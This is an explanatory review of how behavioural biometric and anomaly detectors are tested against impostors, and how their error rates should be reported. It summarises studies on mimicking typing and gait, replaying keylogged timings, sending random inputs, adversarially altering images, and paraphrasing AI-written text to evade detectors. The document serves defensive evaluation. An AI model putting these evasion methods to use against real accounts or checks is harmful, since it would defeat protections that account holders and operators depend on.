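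The figures for ten and 50 tries need to be compared with the same number of ordinary impostor attempts, which Negi and colleagues don't do. If every ordinary attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of passing, ten attempts would succeed against 64% of users, more than the 52% in the table. The true figure for ordinary attempts would be lower, because some users are much easier to impersonate than others, but the ten-try result alone doesn't prove that a clever search beats picking recordings at random. The first try is better evidence, because it passed the Manhattan detector 27% of the time, nearly three times the equal error rate.

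A stricter threshold gave limited protection. When Negi and colleagues set the Manhattan detector to reject half of the user's own attempts, ten tries with recorded samples broke into nearly half of the accounts. The same search also worked on swipes from 98 people, where a random forest had an equal error rate of 6.9%. The search broke into 3% of accounts on the first try, 42% within ten tries and 79% within 50.

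Habib, Khan and colleagues (2023) compared several such attacks in *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks*. On typing data, random draws from a bell curve fitted to the population did better overall than the search by Negi and colleagues against all four detectors tested. The 2023 paper's own attack did better still. It looks for regions where several people's behaviour overlaps and tries the centres of those regions first.

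They used half of the people in each data set to prepare the attack and the other half as victims, then exchanged the groups. These are the results against a support vector machine, a standard two-class method:

| Behaviour | People | Equal error rate | Users broken on first try | Within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 51 | 7% | 14% | 52% |
| Touch | 99 | 23% | 43% | 92% |
| Mouse | 59 | 29% | 92% | 100% |
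| Gait | 118 | 11% | 31% | 61% |
| Voice | 118 | 3% | 9% | 30% |

The touch and mouse detectors were weak to begin with, partly because they judged a single swipe or movement. A system that combined several movements before deciding would have a lower equal error rate, but it would give the impostor more time on the device. The typing and voice figures are more worrying because those detectors did well in the zero-effort test.

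### Impostors who have seen the victim elsewhere

An intruder who can't get data from the device that does the checking may still be able to watch the victim elsewhere. Suppose a phone recognises its owner's walk and keeps the profile in protected storage, but the intruder steals readings from the owner's fitness tracker. A wrist moves differently from a pocket, so these readings don't fit the phone's profile. The intruder can ask other people to walk with both devices, learn how the two sets of readings relate, and use this to convert the victim's tracker readings into estimates of the phone's.

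In *When Your Fitness Tracker Betrays You*, Eberz, Lovisotto and colleagues tested how well such conversions work. They recorded 30 people in two sessions, between 5 and 30 days apart, and treated each person in turn as the victim. For each feature, they scored the difference between the converted and real values from 0, where the two distributions match, to 1, where they hardly overlap. They then averaged these scores, giving more weight to the features that best distinguish people.

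Within one session, the average score over all users was 0.07 for mouse movements, where the intruder had trackpad data, 0.08 for both touch and eye movements, 0.09 for heartbeat signals, and 0.15 for gait, which makes gait the hardest of the five to predict from another device. Data from about ten other people gave most of the benefit. An intruder with several sources could choose the best one for each feature.

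Eberz and colleagues made no login attempts, so their scores can be used to rank the five kinds of behaviour but don't measure how many impostors would get in. For gait, Habib and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that did measure this. Attacks using only knowledge of the population succeeded against 15% to 60% of victims within five attempts, depending on the detector. Adding some knowledge of the victim's own walk raised the range to between 20% and 80%.

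### People who practise copying a victim

In *I can be You*, the best-known test of human imitators, Tey, Gupta and Gao (2013) attacked the scaled Manhattan detector, which had performed best of 14 detectors in an earlier comparison. They set its threshold for each victim at the equal error rate.

The 84 people who played attackers first typed a password 200 times in their own way. A week later, each was assigned one of ten victims and practised for 30 to 45 minutes with a program called Mimesis. After every attempt, Mimesis showed how each timing differed from the victim's average and marked the worst differences in red. It did not show how much the victim's timings varied, so the attackers couldn't calculate their real scores.

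| | Easy password | Harder password |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 37 | 47 |
| Average pass rate before training | 24% | 20% |
| Average over all attempts during training | 47% | 29% |
| Average over each attacker's best 20 attempts in a row | 63% | 42% |
| Attackers who passed at least 80% of the time before training | 1 | 0 |
| Attackers who did so in their best 20 attempts | 22 | 11 |

Tey and colleagues emphasise the best 20 attempts, arguing that the others include experiments and moments of boredom. The best attempts are a reasonable way to estimate what a trained attacker can do, but comparing them with the figures from before training, which cover all attempts, exaggerates the improvement. When all attempts are counted both before and after training, the increase for the harder password is not statistically significant. The real effect of training probably lies between the two measures.

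Results also varied widely between attackers. Of the 84, 56 improved, 12 stayed the same and 16 got worse. Some attackers nearly always pass and others rarely do, so the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is lower than the 95% an operator would calculate by assuming that everyone has a 63% chance each time.

For the last stage, Tey and colleagues picked 14 attackers, a sixth of the participants, who seemed keen and able. These attackers repeated the earlier training, then practised with full information about the victim, including the variation in each timing. They could take up to two hours and earn a bonus. Their pass rate reached 99% for both passwords. This result required full information and selected attackers, but Habib and colleagues quote it as the result of partial knowledge.

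The average is the right figure for a company worried about an ordinary colleague who has obtained the victim's timings. If the possible attackers include anyone with talent, full information and an afternoon to practise, the company should use the 99% figure. Even without training, one participant's natural typing was so close to the assigned victim's that it passed more than 80% of the time.

Habib and colleagues list similar experiments with other kinds of behaviour. In one, 13 people tried to copy the walks of four victims, with 15 attempts each, and passed 42% of the time. In another, researchers picked nine good voice mimics from 201 people, and those nine passed 33% of the time. In a third, 32 participants copied touch behaviour after training with an app and passed 86% of the time.

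### Programs that replay or compose behaviour

A program can imitate a user's typing without practice. In *Snoop-Forge-Replay Attacks on Continuous Verification With Keystrokes*, Rahman, Balagani and Phoha (2013) attacked systems that keep checking the typist after login. Their attack records some of the victim's keystrokes with a keylogger, a program that secretly logs typing, and uses the stolen timings to forge typing.

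In his dissertation, Rahman (2013) tested two detectors on 50 users, who had each typed about 1,200 to 2,300 keystrokes of free text. The detectors had equal error rates of 10% to 15% against zero-effort impostors. Rahman then sent 10,000 forged attempts per user and concluded that the zero-effort pass rates had become meaningless. In a further 2,640 experiments, four leading verification methods were all vulnerable, and 20 to 100 stolen keystrokes were enough for an attack. Someone who types 40 words a minute produces 100 keystrokes in about half a minute.

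A program may also outperform human forgers with less information about the victim. Habib and colleagues summarise a 2006 handwriting study in which Ballard and colleagues collected 11,038 samples from 50 people. The equal error rate was 5.5% in the zero-effort test and 20.6% against the nine best human forgers. It rose to 27.4% against a program that was given only the victim's general style, such as cursive or block letters, and generated writing from the statistics of another person with that style.

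Attacks using artificial behaviour have not always succeeded. *Keystroke-Dynamics Authentication Against Synthetic Forgeries* (2010) reported that a typing detector withstood simulated programs that drew their timings from statistics about other people. Negi and colleagues consider its data, from 20 users, too limited to support a conclusion, and their own artificial samples did much better against newer detectors.

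Habib and colleagues propose a way to recognise attacks built from population data. A user whose attempt fails usually tries again in much the same way, while the attacking program switches to a different style. Their check therefore compares two consecutive rejected attempts with each other and with the user's normal behaviour. On average, it identified 94% of the attack samples and wrongly flagged 3% of the user's own rejected attempts as attacks.

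That would let a system lock out the program without locking out a clumsy user. But the check needs two failures before it can act, so it can't stop an attack that succeeds on the first try. It is also unlikely to catch an attacker who has a recording of the victim, because the attacker's failed attempts would resemble the victim's. An attacker who knew about the check could take smaller steps, although the search would then need more attempts.

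### Imitation outside the laboratory

Defenders of these systems can fairly object that the impostors had help in the laboratory that a login page would not give them. Mimesis gave them the victim's average timings and immediate feedback, and they could make hundreds of attempts. A login page may lock the account after a few failures.

However, an impostor can practise beforehand on a private copy of the detector. More than half of the 84 attackers reached their best run in under 20 minutes. Getting the victim's timings is harder, but may not take long either. Tey and colleagues found that ten recorded attempts were enough to estimate the victim's average to within 10% in 74% of cases, but gave a good estimate of the victim's variation in only 21%. The 99% result would therefore need a longer recording or a stolen profile. Limits on attempts also give less protection against a patient attacker,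 who can spread the tries over several weeks, as Negi and colleagues point out.

Everyday conditions also make users harder to authenticate. In *Keystroke Biometrics*, Tey, Gupta and colleagues had 111 people type under conditions such as background music, exercise and playing a game. The rate at which the detectors rejected genuine users rose by an average of 3.6 to 5 percentage points. An operator who loosens the threshold to compensate will also admit more impostors.

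The objection is stronger for touch and gait. A program can easily send false keystrokes to a website, but to forge a swipe on someone's phone it has to fake the sensor readings or move something across the screen. Serwadda and Phoha built a Lego robot that forged swipes using population statistics. The robot had to be next to the phone, though, which rules out most people who might buy a stolen password.

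Checking several kinds of behaviour at once may also help. Habib and colleagues describe a study of 20 people by Stanciu and colleagues, in which a population attack raised the equal error rate of a typing detector to between 31.5% and 50.6%. When the detector also used the phone's motion sensors, the rate was between 0.2% and 14.9%. Acar and colleagues studied 34 people wearing smartwatches. Impostors who had watched videos of the victim typing passed 3.5% to 11.5% of the time, hardly more often than zero-effort impostors, who passed 2.5% to 11% of the time. But a video doesn't contain the watch's readings, and an intruder who had stolen those, as in the fitness-tracker example, might do considerably better.

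Behaviour is also usually only one of several checks that an impostor has to pass. The experiments by Negi and colleagues and by Tey and colleagues gave the attacker the password, so their figures measure what the behavioural check adds once the password has leaked. With a pass rate of 10%, the check still stops nine in ten impostors who have the password. Against Tey and colleagues' trained attackers in their best runs on the easy password, it stops fewer than four in ten.

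Multiplying an impostor's pass rates on two checks gives the chance of passing both only if the checks fail independently. A keylogger on the victim's computer records the password and the typing rhythm together, so an intruder who has one probably has the other. Confirming the login on a separate phone adds more protection in that case because the intruder has to compromise a second device.

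## Reporting error so that the worst case shows

Studies of detectors usually report one average error over all users and all attackers. Two detectors can have the same average even if one of them lets the same intruder in every time.

### Two detectors with the same average

Suppose that a company tests two detectors against 20 impostors, each of whom makes many attempts:

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated |
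|---|---|---|
| What happens | Every impostor passes 5% of checks | One impostor always passes, 19 never do |
| Average pass rate | 5% | 5% |
| Highest pass rate of any impostor | 5% | 100% |
| Chance that an impostor passes three checks in a row | 0.01% | 5% |
| Chance that an impostor passes at least once in 20 tries | 64% | 5% |

Eberz (2018), in *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, calls evenly spread errors random and concentrated ones systematic. Systematic errors are worse in a system that keeps checking the user after login, because an impostor who always passes can stay indefinitely, while random errors soon expose every intruder. Random errors let more impostors in on a login page that allows unlimited attempts with no penalty for failed ones. In the worst case, a detector with systematic errors is never better than one with random errors,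 because the intruder may be the one person who always passes, or may recruit that person.

Researchers have known since at least 1998 that errors fall unequally on different people. That year, Doddington and colleagues sorted the users of speaker recognition systems into sheep, goats, lambs and wolves. Goats are hard to recognise, lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating others. But when Eberz surveyed 25 systems for continuous authentication, only two of the publications gave the pass rate for each pair of attacker and victim. Such a table takes a lot of space, since 100 users make 9,900 pairs.

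*Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* (2017), a paper by Eberz and co-authors, examined 16 data sets of eye movements, gait, touch and mouse movements, and found that systematic errors were very common. According to the figures in Eberz's thesis, at least one attacker always passed in nine of the 16. Five of the data sets show how much the pattern varies:

| Behaviour | Equal error rate | Gini coefficient of pass rates | Highest pass rate | Pairs always accepted |
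|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements while browsing | 0.9% | 0.96 | 29% | 0% |
| Touch, between sessions | 3.0% | 0.75 | 40% | 0% |
| Eye movements in one session | 6.9% | 0.92 | 100% | 2% |
| The same, without pupil size | 19.8% | 0.77 | 100% | 9% |
| Gait, second data set | 28.4% | 0.59 | 100% | 12% |

Eberz and co-authors propose the Gini coefficient as a measure of systematic errors. Economists use it to measure income inequality within a country, and here it measures how unequally wrongful acceptances are distributed among attackers. It is 0 if every attacker passes equally often and close to 1 if a few attackers account for nearly all the acceptances. In the constructed example, it is 0 for the evenly spread errors and 0.95 for the concentrated ones.

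Eberz considered two simpler measures before the Gini coefficient. The first, the highest pass rate, was 100% in most of the data sets, and it tends to rise with the number of participants because a larger study is more likely to include two people who behave alike. The second, the share of pairs in which the attacker always passes, is unreliable with few samples per person, because a pass rate of 100% is then hard to tell from one slightly below it. The Gini coefficient has a fixed scale and doesn't depend on the average error.

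That independence is also a weakness. A detector that accepts everyone has a Gini coefficient of 0, while one that accepts a single impostor in 20, and that one only 1% of the time, has a coefficient of 0.95. Eberz therefore recommends reporting the coefficient together with the average, but even then it can mislead about the worst case. The gait data have the lowest coefficient of the 16 data sets but the largest share of pairs in which the attacker always passes. Eye movements while browsing have one of the two highest coefficients, although no attacker passed more than 29% of the time.

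The same problem affects one of Eberz's main conclusions. Pupil size distinguishes most people well but consistently fails to separate people with similar pupils. Removing it raised the average error and lowered the Gini coefficient, so Eberz argues that a distinctive feature can make a system less secure. However, the coefficient fell because many more attackers were getting in. Without pupil size, the share of pairs in which the attacker always passed rose from 2% to 9%, and it also rose in the two comparisons across several sessions.

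Reporting the pass rates themselves is more informative, including the median, the highest, and the share of attackers above some level, such as 50%. The highest rate needs a second test because it may be due to luck. Among 1,000 attackers who each have a 30% chance of passing an attempt, about two will pass all five of their attempts. If the tester brings those two back and one of them passes all ten new attempts, that person's pass rate is at least 74%, with 95% confidence.

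False alarms can be easier to deal with when they fall on a few users. If a detector keeps rejecting the same legitimate users, the operator can give them a different check and leave everyone else's unchanged.

### Equal error rate and area under the curve

Many studies summarise a detector by its equal error rate or by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve shows what share of attacks the detector catches at each false alarm rate from 0 to 100%. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal event, so guessing gives 50%.

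The AUC is an average over all false alarm rates, including many that no operator would accept. Suppose detector X ranks every attack as more suspicious than 95% of normal events but less suspicious than the other 5%. Detector Y ranks 90% of attacks above every normal event and scores the other 10% like normal events. Both have an AUC of 95%. At a false alarm rate of 4%, X catches no attacks and Y catches about 90%. The equal error rate is even more misleading here, because it favours X, with 5% against 9% for Y.

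Sugrim, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems*, found similar reversals with real data. They rebuilt a touch detector with an equal error rate of 19.8% and a signature detector with one of 18.5%. An operator who can accept a 10% pass rate might switch to the signature detector because its equal error rate is lower, but the system would then accept 60% of legitimate attempts instead of 80%.

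Sugrim and colleagues also show that overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, depends on the mix of test data. One scoring method was about 60% accurate when half of the measurements came from impostors, and about 90% accurate when nine in ten did, because the detector could then reject nearly everything and usually be right. Of the 35 authentication papers they reviewed, 23 used unbalanced test data.

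Their alternative is to publish the whole curve along with a frequency count of scores, a chart with one histogram of legitimate users' scores and another of impostors' scores. The chart uses raw counts instead of percentages, so a reader can see if one group is much larger. The overlap between the histograms shows where errors come from and how much a small change in the threshold would matter.

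The chart is useful for choosing a threshold, but it combines all impostors in one histogram. The two detectors tested on 20 impostors could produce identical charts, so this kind of chart can't replace a breakdown by attacker.

Sugrim and colleagues also reject the Gini coefficient, because they say it equals 2 × AUC − 1 and so has the same flaws as AUC. But that formula is for a different measure with the same name. Eberz's touch data have a coefficient of 0.75 for wrongful acceptances and another of 0.55 for wrongful rejections, whereas a single curve has only one area, so the formula would give only one coefficient.

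### Random inputs that the detector accepts

Tests with human impostors also leave out inputs that no human would produce. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, studied an attacker who bypasses the camera or touchscreen and sends a list of numbers directly to the detector, for example through a badly configured online service. The attacker has never observed the user, knows only how many numbers the detector expects and their range, and picks each one uniformly at random.

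One study tested random inputs as an attack on 16 detectors, one for each combination of four kinds of biometric data and four learning methods. Nine of them accepted random inputs more often than other people's data. In the most extreme case, a face recogniser accepted other people 3% of the time and random inputs 78% of the time, so an attacker using random inputs would need fewer than two attempts on average.

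This happens because training penalises these detectors for misjudging examples from the user or other people, but not for how they classify the empty space between and around those examples. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement from 0 to 1, where the user's values all lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it. A detector that accepts anything below 0.5 makes no errors on either group, but it also accepts half of all random inputs.

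As the number of measurements grows, the share of the space that real people occupy shrinks toward zero. If a user's values cover at most half the range of each of n measurements, they fill no more than 1/2ⁿ of the space. For the face recogniser, which uses 512 measurements, Zhao and colleagues put the average user's share at about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸. Almost every random input therefore falls where neither the user nor anyone else in the training data has values, and the detector's decision there is an incidental result of training.

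A detector can accept random inputs far more often for one user than for others. A voice detector accepted only 1% of random inputs on average, but nearly all of them for one of its 118 users. Experiments with artificial data suggest that this can happen when a user's behaviour is unusually varied. When Zhao and colleagues made one user's behaviour more varied than everyone else's, the accepted region for that user grew to cover almost the whole space, while the averages over all users hardly changed.

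Their remedy is to add artificial examples to the training data and label them as impostors. The values are random but concentrated away from the user's average, so the detector learns to reject the empty space. The results for five of the detectors were:

| Detector | Other people accepted | Random inputs accepted | Other people accepted, with remedy | Random inputs accepted, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
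| Face, random forest | 3% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| Face, linear support vector machine | 5% | 15% | 6.5% | 11% |
| Touch, linear support vector machine | 32.5% | 49% | 34% | 1% |
| Touch, neural network | 32.5% | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Gait, radial support vector machine | 14% | 18% | 14% | 4% |

After the change, 14 of the 16 detectors accepted random inputs less often than other people's data. The change worked less well when the attacker sent a random picture instead of random measurements. The program that turns pictures into measurements maps all such pictures to one tiny region, and the artificial examples are unlikely to fall in it. Adding random pictures to the training data reduced the acceptance rate for such pictures to 3% or less.

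All 16 detectors learned from other people's data as well as the user's. Zhao and colleagues expect a one-class detector that measures distance from the user's examples to accept far fewer random inputs, but they leave tests on real data to later work. Theory supports this expectation, since rejecting low-density inputs is the best rule against an attacker who picks inputs uniformly at random.

Random inputs come from one particular attacking distribution, so even 78% is an average-case figure. The worst case is at least that bad and may be worse. The remedy also doesn't help against an intruder who has watched the user, because that intruder's inputs fall in the same region as the user's own.

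### Image and text detectors under attack

A better-informed attacker can adjust an input step by step until the detector's score improves. Researchers do this with image detectors by changing the brightness of each pixel within a small limit. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), the detector alters an image slightly in several ways and checks whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer. The classifier's answers tend to be less stable for images that an attacker has doctored to fool it.

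When the attack did not target the detector, the AUC was 80% with pixel changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, and 73% with changes of up to 8. When the attack targeted the detector as well, the AUC fell to 9% and 5%. An AUC this far below 50% means the doctored images generally looked more normal to the detector than the untouched ones.

This result exaggerates the danger in one respect. The attacks that evaded the detector fooled the classifier less often, and an attacker could rarely do both. A tester should therefore count the attempts that do both. If 95% of doctored images evade the detector but only 10% of those still fool the classifier, the attack succeeds 9.5% of the time. A stronger search for attacks might succeed more often, and the paper does not claim that the detector is robust.

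Detectors that look for defects in photographs of products have the same weakness. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports AUCs above 75% on clean pictures and between about 21% and 34% under attack. With a defence and four normal pictures to learn from, the detector reached AUCs of 76%, 62% and 59% under attack on three data sets. This is a large recovery, but two of the three results are not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

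Some studies now report the lowest result as well as the average. *TriScore* (2026) tests its detector with ten attacks on each of four image classifiers and reports that the AUC never fell below 62%. It also reports the spread between attacks, which on one classifier was smaller than for the closest rivals. Both figures are more useful than an average alone. But the ten attacks target the classifier and don't adapt to the detector, so 62% is the minimum over a fixed list, not a guarantee. The paper reports adaptive attacks separately.

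A reader also needs to know which inputs the attacker could change. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the AUC fell further when the attack altered both the normal and the foreign images than when it altered only one group. An intruder who only wants to get in controls only their own inputs, so a test that alters both groups can overstate the threat. That test is appropriate if the attacker can also tamper with legitimate inputs to cause false alarms.

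Harmless changes to a text can by themselves greatly raise a detector's false alarm rate. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) examines nine detectors of AI-written text, each with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered human documents. Inserting invisible characters made one detector flag 98% of human documents and another 81%. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets raised the rate to about 70% for two other detectors. Neither change had much effect on several of the detectors. If an operator sets the threshold on clean documents, the false alarm rate may exceed the tolerated level once someone copies text through software that adds such characters.

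Rewriting is harder to defend against because it leaves no odd characters. Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a program to paraphrase AI-written text to evade several detectors, and the average detection rate fell to 2.4% at a false alarm rate of 1%. Flagging documents at random would catch 1% at the same false alarm rate. The attack also worked on detectors not used in training, so keeping the detector secret may not help much.

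### What a certificate covers

A mathematical guarantee can replace an open-ended search, but it may cover only one of the two errors. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies image detectors that keep learning from the images they receive and may gradually absorb bad examples. Its system, WARDEN, sets the rejection threshold by a method that guarantees an average false alarm rate of at most 10%. In the experiments, the rate averaged 6% and reached up to 11.4% in individual runs, which an average guarantee allows. The guarantee does not cover the pass rate, the share of bad examples the detector accepts, so a buyer cannot infer that rate from the word "certified". The paper describes the system's contribution as safety, not detection power.

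Other certificates do concern attacks, but they cover only changes within stated limits, as do those proposed for network detectors. Zhao and colleagues doubt that this kind of protection extends to random inputs, which needn't be close to anything the detector has seen. It also doesn't cover an intruder who starts from an input the detector already accepts, and someone who has watched normal use has many of these to choose from.

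### How many alarms are real

Even a detector with low error rates may produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Stefan Axelsson drew attention to this base-rate problem in intrusion detection in 1999. If h is the share of events that come from intruders, then

share of alarms that are real = h · (1 − pass rate) / [ h · (1 − pass rate) + (1 − h) · false alarm rate ]

Cárdenas (2006), in *Design and Evaluation of Decision Making Algorithms for Information Security*, considers a network with a million events a day, of which 65 are hostile. The detector catches 67% of the hostile events and raises false alarms on only 0.0276% of normal ones. It therefore raises about 44 real alarms and 276 false ones, so 14% of its alarms are real. Catching every attack would raise that share to only 19%, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its value would raise it to 61%.

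Now suppose that the intruders learn to imitate normal use and evade detection 95% of the time. The analysts still receive about 279 alarms a day, compared with 320 before, but only three of them are real. They could easily mistake this drop of about an eighth for a quiet week.

Operators rarely know h, and intruders can change it. Cárdenas therefore recommends comparing detectors over a range of plausible values of h and proposes a curve that plots the detection rate against the share of alarms that are false.

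### What to report

The office account can serve as an example of a full report. The detector uses the best rule against the intruder who wants files, rejecting half of all downloads at random and accepting everything else.

| Item | Office account |
|---|---|
| Attacker's set | The intruder knows the rule and the employee's habits, can't forward mail, and downloads in at least 30% of actions |
| Tolerance | 5% of the employee's actions, or about five false alarms a day |
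| Worst-case pass rate | 85% of the intruder's actions |
| Average-case pass rate | 70%, for test attacks with 60% downloads and 40% document openings |
| Spread over attackers | From 50% for an intruder who only downloads to 85% for one who downloads three times in ten |
| Spread over users | The worst case is 92.5% for a colleague who downloads twice as often as this employee |
| Attempts allowed | If the first alarm ends the intrusion, an intruder gets ten files in about one case in 1,000 |
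| Alarms that are real | About 0.3% in the worst case, if one action in 1,000 is hostile |
| Strength of the search | Exact, because the calculation covers every distribution in the attacker's set |

No single figure would be enough to judge this detector. An intruder who needs ten files will almost certainly set off an alarm before getting them all, even though a pass rate of 85% sounds hopeless. But ending the session at every alarm would mostly interrupt the employee, because nearly all the alarms would be false.

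The line on attempts should also include the number of actions the detector judges together. A detector that waits for ten swipes before deciding may have an excellent pass rate and still give every thief time to read a message. Of the 30 touch studies that Georgiev and colleagues reviewed, 17% reported results only for groups of swipes.

The average-case line needs a note on how the testers chose their data. According to *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication*, training on data from the person who later acts as the attacker can make error rates look 63% lower, and picking training data at random from the whole record can make them look 81% lower. A true rate of 10% would then appear as 3.7% or 1.9%.

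An exact calculation like the one for the office account is seldom possible, so testers usually search for good attacks. The highest pass rate they find is only a lower bound on the worst-case pass rate, and a search that finds no successful attack leaves that bound at zero. If one attack fails 300 times in a row, the testers can be 95% sure that it passes less than 1% of the time, but a different attack might always pass. The report should state what the testers knew about the detector, which methods they used, how many attempts they made, and whether the best pass rate was still rising when they stopped.
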